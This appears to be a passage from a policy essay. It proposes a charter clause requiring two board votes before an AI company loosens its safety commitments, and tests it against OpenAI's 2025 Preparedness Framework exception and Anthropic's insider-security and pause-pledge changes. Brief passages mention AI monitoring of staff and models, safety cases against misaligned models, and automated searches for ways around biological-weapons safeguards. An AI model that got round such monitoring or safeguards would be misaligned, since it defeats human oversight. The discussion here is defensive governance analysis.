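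The rule could apply only to commitments that the company has chosen to protect. New promises could have a trial year during which the company could drop them with an ordinary vote. During that year they would be no firmer than they are today, and a company might never protect any of them. But outsiders would at least see which promises the company was willing to make hard to drop.

A second-vote rule can also put a company behind its competitors. It delays only the change of policy, so a company that can meet its old commitments can keep releasing models, but one that can't has to stop while its rivals continue. Amodei called even a six-week training delay "substantial", because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Requiring every developer to follow the rule by law would reduce this disadvantage. According to Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays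 next frontier model*, Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build its successor. That is a different kind of delay, but it suggests he would accept a wait of roughly that length if his rivals faced it too.

These objections are good reasons for a company acting alone to choose a short wait and a narrow list of protected commitments, but much weaker reasons to let the people who benefit from a loosening approve it in a single vote.

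### A model clause

This clause would go in the charter of a company with an outside trust like Anthropic's. The charter would also need to define what counts as loosening and list the protected commitments.

> A Loosening of a Protected Commitment takes effect only if the Board approves it twice in identical words. After the first vote, the Company shall publish the old and new text with its reasons. The Trust shall elect or re-elect its directors at least 60 days after publication, once it has considered an outside review that it commissioned. The second vote then requires a majority of all directors and a majority of the Trust's directors. Seats added since the first vote do not count. If the Board does not confirm the Loosening within 120 days of publication, the Loosening lapses, and the Board may not reconsider it for one year. The Trust decides whether a change is a Loosening and certifies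 each step. A confirmed Loosening covers only models whose pretraining begins afterwards. Moving a Protected Commitment to another document, or amending this clause, is a Loosening and also requires the Trust's written consent.

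## Running the rule on three real policy changes

OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened their safety frameworks, so a drafter can test the clause on real changes. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the option to lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without similar protections. A month later, Anthropic narrowed its standard for protecting models from theft, and in February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause.

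Neither company has published how its directors voted on these changes, and OpenAI's directors may not have voted at all. The calculations below assume the hardest case for opponents, in which every director supported the change and those who stayed would support it again. If y directors supported the change and a majority is m votes, opponents have to take y − m + 1 of the supporters' seats.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

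Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, the company could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower, whatever other developers did. Under the version published on 15 April 2025, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction and stay more protective than the other developer.

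The next day OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, the first models it had assessed under the new version. Neither reached High in any category, so the exception did not affect that launch, and there is no public sign that OpenAI has used it since.

OpenAI argues that its safeguards prevent less harm once a rival's careless release has raised the risk everyone faces. If anyone can get help with a weapon from another company's model, refusing the same request on ChatGPT protects fewer people. But by this reasoning, the least careful developer decides how much protection the others provide. OpenAI has to stay above the rival's standard, though that standard could be very low.

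Anthropic already had a similar exception. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". GovAI points out that the second version, from October 2024, widened this to cases where another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation, but unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay more protective than the rival.

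The April rewrite loosened other things too. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, and left it to its usage rules and other policies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that the company's list of changes left one out. OpenAI no longer promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models, which have extra training for a particular purpose, unless it was going to release their weights. Under the model clause, each of these changes would need its own vote if the company had protected the commitment involved. Moving persuasion to another policy would also count as a loosening.

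OpenAI has not said who approved the new version, though under its own rule the chief executive could have done so alone.

The five events would have done little here. No shareholder meeting elected OpenAI's directors, because the nonprofit's board chose its own successors. That board had ten members in April 2025, so opponents would have needed to take five of the supporters' seats. By the end of the year Fidji Simo and Larry Summers had left, and nobody had replaced them. David Vélez, Robin Vince and Paul Christiano joined in 2026. If the other eight stayed and still supported the change, it would have passed 8–3 even with all three newcomers against it.

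The safety committee still had the four members the board had appointed in September 2024. If the chief executive alone approved the framework, those four could have cast a real second vote the same week, without any change in membership, but if the full board approved it first, they would only have been repeating their own votes. The first new member, Christiano, joined more than a year later.

METR published a short evaluation of o3 on the day of its release. That evaluation would have satisfied a rule that required only a new outside review, although METR had examined the model and not the framework. If the rule had required only a new model, the release of o3 would have satisfied it one day after the change.

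OpenAI's exception also exposes a gap in the model clause. A company that adopts an exception like this reduces its safeguards only later, when it uses the exception, so those who vote on it have to imagine the rival, the AI model and the danger. By the time the company uses the exception, doing so complies with its framework. The clause could treat each use as a loosening that needs its own second vote. That would be slow if a rival had just released something dangerous, but delay matters less when a company wants to remove safeguards than when it wants to add them.

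### Anthropic's exclusion of trusted insiders

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model with the safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These include a security standard meant to keep model weights highly protected against most theft attempts.

According to Anthropic's version history, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes all sophisticated insiders, which a footnote defines as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer covers theft by an engineer who handles the weights every day and decides to sell them for money.

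Anthropic's reason is that the ASL-3 standard addresses the danger that large numbers of people with little training could use an unguarded model to make weapons. In the company's view, that danger doesn't justify protection against insiders who are sophisticated or working for a state. This reasoning is plausible for a spy, whose government would probably keep the stolen model to itself. It is less convincing for an employee who publishes the weights, because then anybody could use the model without its safeguards. Anthropic also said it was committed to improving its protections against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels.

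Anthropic calls this a "minor revision". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, disagreed the day after Opus 4 came out. He pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees could get access to systems that process weights. If a large share of the staff could, Anthropic had given up much of the standard just before it had to meet it. By the test suggested earlier, the change was a loosening either way, because the old text covered the engineer's case and the new text doesn't.

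The approval rule was the same as today's, so the decision lay with the board. Its four members that day were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, the investor Yasmin Razavi and Jay Kreps. Dario Amodei, who proposed the change, and his sister Daniela held half the votes. TIME had reported that the Trust would be able to choose three of five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 Kreps was the only one of the four it had chosen.

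Two weeks later, the Trust chose Reed Hastings as the fifth director, as Los Angeles Times' *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025) reported on 28 May. A majority is three votes on a board of either four or five, so opponents needed two of the supporters' seats in both cases. Because Hastings replaced nobody, the change would have passed 4–1 even if he had opposed it, yet his appointment would have satisfied a rule that required one new director.

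The other events were either private or did not happen. Anthropic was not yet publicly listed, so the date of any shareholder vote is unknown, and the company had not announced a safety committee. An outside reviewer doing the yearly check of its procedures would have had no reason to question the footnote.

The next-generation rule would have mattered most, but its effect would have depended on its wording. Opus 4 was a new generation by name, following Claude 3.7. If the looser terms had started with the next generation by name, they would have applied eight days after publication to the model they were needed for. A rule that applied them only to models whose pretraining began at least six months after publication would have kept Opus 4 under the old standard for as long as it was in use.

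The model clause would have had the same effect on the launch. The Trust could not have held its election before 13 July, 60 days after publication, and by then Opus 4 had been on sale for seven weeks. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, delay the model or use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. One example in the policy is storing the weights in an isolated network used for nothing else. That might have taken a lot of time and been inconvenient, all to guard against a threat the company considered remote. The trustees could have reduced the burden by agreeing to a 30-day suspension, but they would have had to do so publicly.

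### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under that policy, if the company could not protect a model that needed ASL-3, even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It would also pause training any equally capable model until the security standard was in place.

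Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, a week after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six weeks before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It kept the ASL-3 protections and dropped the pledge. It also turned stronger measures, including security against theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could relax if competitors lagged behind, and now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

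Besides citing the unclear thresholds, the politics and the cost of the highest safeguards, Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI also argues that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it had reached a threshold, because doing so could mean very expensive safeguards or a pause.

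Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for. That weakens any claim that the change was urgent, because a company preparing for a future problem can usually wait two to four months for a second vote.

Commentators disagree more about how much the old promise was worth than about whether the new text promises less. Semafor described the old promise as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. GovAI thinks that the pledge was always conditional, because of the exception for careless rivals, and that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. But it also thinks that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it, and it notes that others consider the old commitment stronger than people now suggest. Mowshowitz quotes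 Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about the company, which includes abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Karnofsky calls the move away from implied promises to pause the new policy's biggest change. A second-vote rule can apply without settling what the old promise was worth, because someone relied on that promise and the new text removes it.

On 24 February the board included the two Amodeis, Razavi, Kreps and Hastings. Chris Liddell joined the same month, but it is unclear whether he arrived in time to vote. Opponents would have needed three seats whether the change had five supporters or six.

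*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) records that the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan on 14 April. He replaced nobody, so the board grew to seven. Kreps left in May. The table shows what the vote would have been at each date if every newcomer had opposed the change.

| Date | Liddell voted in February | Liddell arrived too late to vote |
|---|---|---|
| After Narasimhan joined | 6–1 | 5–2 |
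| After Kreps left | 5–1 | 4–2 |

The change passes every time, but 4–2 is close. A majority of six is four, so one switched vote would have defeated it. If each of the four returning directors had an independent 10% chance of switching, the change would have failed 34% of the time.

Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar were already trustees in February. Only Ben Bernanke, whose appointment Anthropic announced in July, and Christopher Stubbs, who came in October, joined after the change. If the Trust had voted for the change in February and again in October, the three earlier trustees could have confirmed it even if both new ones had opposed it.

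A shareholder vote would have come late. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that annual stock awards for outside directors start with the 2027 annual meeting, which is probably the first since the company listed. The founders would normally decide any ratification vote there.

The safety and risk committee that Reuters reported in October consists of Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan was certainly new since the first vote, and Liddell may have been. If the change had needed the committee's approval, either could have stopped it, but it isn't clear that the committee existed in the spring.

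GovAI came close to providing an external review. It published its analysis of the rewrite by 17 March, within three weeks of the change, so a review in time for a second vote was feasible. GovAI's view was negative at first but became more positive on closer reading, so its opinion would probably have helped the proposers. METR's review in May covered the February Risk Report, not the policy.

A rule that identifies the next generation by model name would probably have let the looser terms apply to Mythos Preview, 42 days after the change. A rule based on when pretraining began would have kept the old terms for every model whose pretraining started before 24 August. That almost certainly includes Claude Opus 5.5, which came out four weeks after that date.

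Keeping the old text would not necessarily have forced a pause. Under version 2.2, a model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work needed ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case explaining how the company had reduced the risk from models pursuing the wrong goals. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to write that case. For higher thresholds, version 2.2 required Anthropic to describe the necessary safeguards before it trained or deployed a model that reached them. So the main effect of keeping version 2.2 might have been to make Anthropic write the case and publish a full definition of ASL-4, which it never finished.

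### The model clause and the Trust's new seat

Under the model clause, Anthropic would have published the change on 24 February. The Trust could have held its election on or after 25 April, and the second vote would have been due by 24 June. Narasimhan was on the board throughout that period, and Kreps left during it.

That departure gave the trustees a seat to fill. If they had chosen Liddell as well as Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, four of the seven directors would have been theirs, and they could have replaced Kreps with another sceptic. With Narasimhan and the new director opposed, the change would still have passed an ordinary vote 5–2. But the Trust's own directors would have split 2–2, and the clause requires a majority of them, so the trustees could have stopped the change without dismissing anybody.

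The case reveals a flaw in the clause, though. To stop a company from creating seats for its allies, the clause excludes seats added since the first vote. Narasimhan's arrival raised the board to seven. If that seat was new, his vote wouldn't have counted, although the Trust, not the proposer, had chosen him. The count among the Trust's directors would then have been 2–1 in favour, and the change would have passed. A better version would exclude only added seats that the outside selector doesn't fill.

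The Trust would also need this power in writing. Popular AI notes that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy, and a company could argue that its safety policy is part of its strategy.

### The three cases compared

The table gives the public facts about each event. For the board, it shows how many supporters' seats had changed hands by the date of the event and how many such changes opponents needed. "By name" means the next model the company announced. The later date is the earliest start of pretraining under the six-month test.

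| Event | OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | Anthropic, 14 May 2025 | Anthropic, 24 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder meeting | None; directors chose their successors | Date not public | Probably 2027; founders hold 50.1% |
| Changed board | Newcomers in 2026, whom sitting directors chose; 2 of 5 seats, both through departures | 28 May 2025, one newcomer from the Trust; 0 of 2 seats | 14 April 2026, one newcomer from the Trust; 0 of 3 seats |
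| Changed safety committee | One newcomer in 2026; the board chose the members | No committee announced | Two members by October 2026, one or both new; the board chose them |
| Fresh external review | METR on o3, the next day | None known | GovAI by 17 March 2026, without a vote |
| Next model generation | o3 by name, 1 day; otherwise 15 October 2025 | Opus 4 by name, 8 days; otherwise 14 November 2025 | Mythos Preview by name, 42 days; otherwise 24 August 2026 |

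Newcomers did not take enough supporters' seats in time to reverse a unanimous vote in any of the cases, so the result doesn't depend on what the newcomers thought. A closer first vote could change the result. If Anthropic's board of four had approved the insider change 3–1, for example, replacing one supporter with an opponent would have been enough, but Hastings did not replace anyone.

How the newcomers would have voted is guesswork. Hastings told the Los Angeles Times that he was joining because "I believe in their approach to AI development", which suggests he was unlikely to oppose a change the company called minor. Narasimhan joined seven weeks after Anthropic had publicly dropped its pledge to pause, and someone who thought dropping it was a serious mistake might have declined the seat. He was also a director when the July version reduced staff access to unredacted Risk Reports, but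 his vote on it isn't public. At OpenAI, Christiano is the newcomer most likely to have objected. Vélez and Vince may have been less willing to object because their companies are OpenAI customers.

This evidence probably understates what an intervening election could do. All of these people joined after the changes took effect, when opposing them would have meant reopening a settled question. Under the clause, the Trust would have chosen directors while a loosening was pending and could have asked candidates about it. We don't know whether the trustees would have wanted sceptics. Anthropic consulted them on policy changes under its own rules, and they didn't publicly object to any of these three.

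### What the companies changed afterwards

OpenAI's exception for careless rivals was still in the framework on 1 September 2026, two weeks after the company announced a rewrite. The new version could remove, keep or widen it.

Anthropic restored some of the protection against insiders, mostly as an aim. The July 2026 version recommends that, once models can automate AI research, the whole industry should have controls that prevent even malicious employees with the highest access from gaining significant help in causing a catastrophe. These controls should cover the chief executive too. Anthropic's own plan for that stage is to log all critical development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. This plan is broader than the old footnote, but it comes from the Roadmap, whose goals are not binding.

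Anthropic does sometimes meet those goals. In October it announced that it had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, ahead of a January 2027 target, and it removed the goal from the Roadmap. Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met.

None of the four versions after 3.0 restored the pledge to pause. Version 3.2 strengthened the Trust's role in outside reviews, and version 3.4 reduced staff access to reports but added a duty to disclose redactions. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic had activated part of its policy by 19 November, but doesn't specify which part.

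The training delay that Amodei announced that month does not restore the pledge, because he chose it himself and will decide when it ends. Under the old text, if the company had failed to meet the required safeguards, it would have had to pause and fix the problem before resuming.
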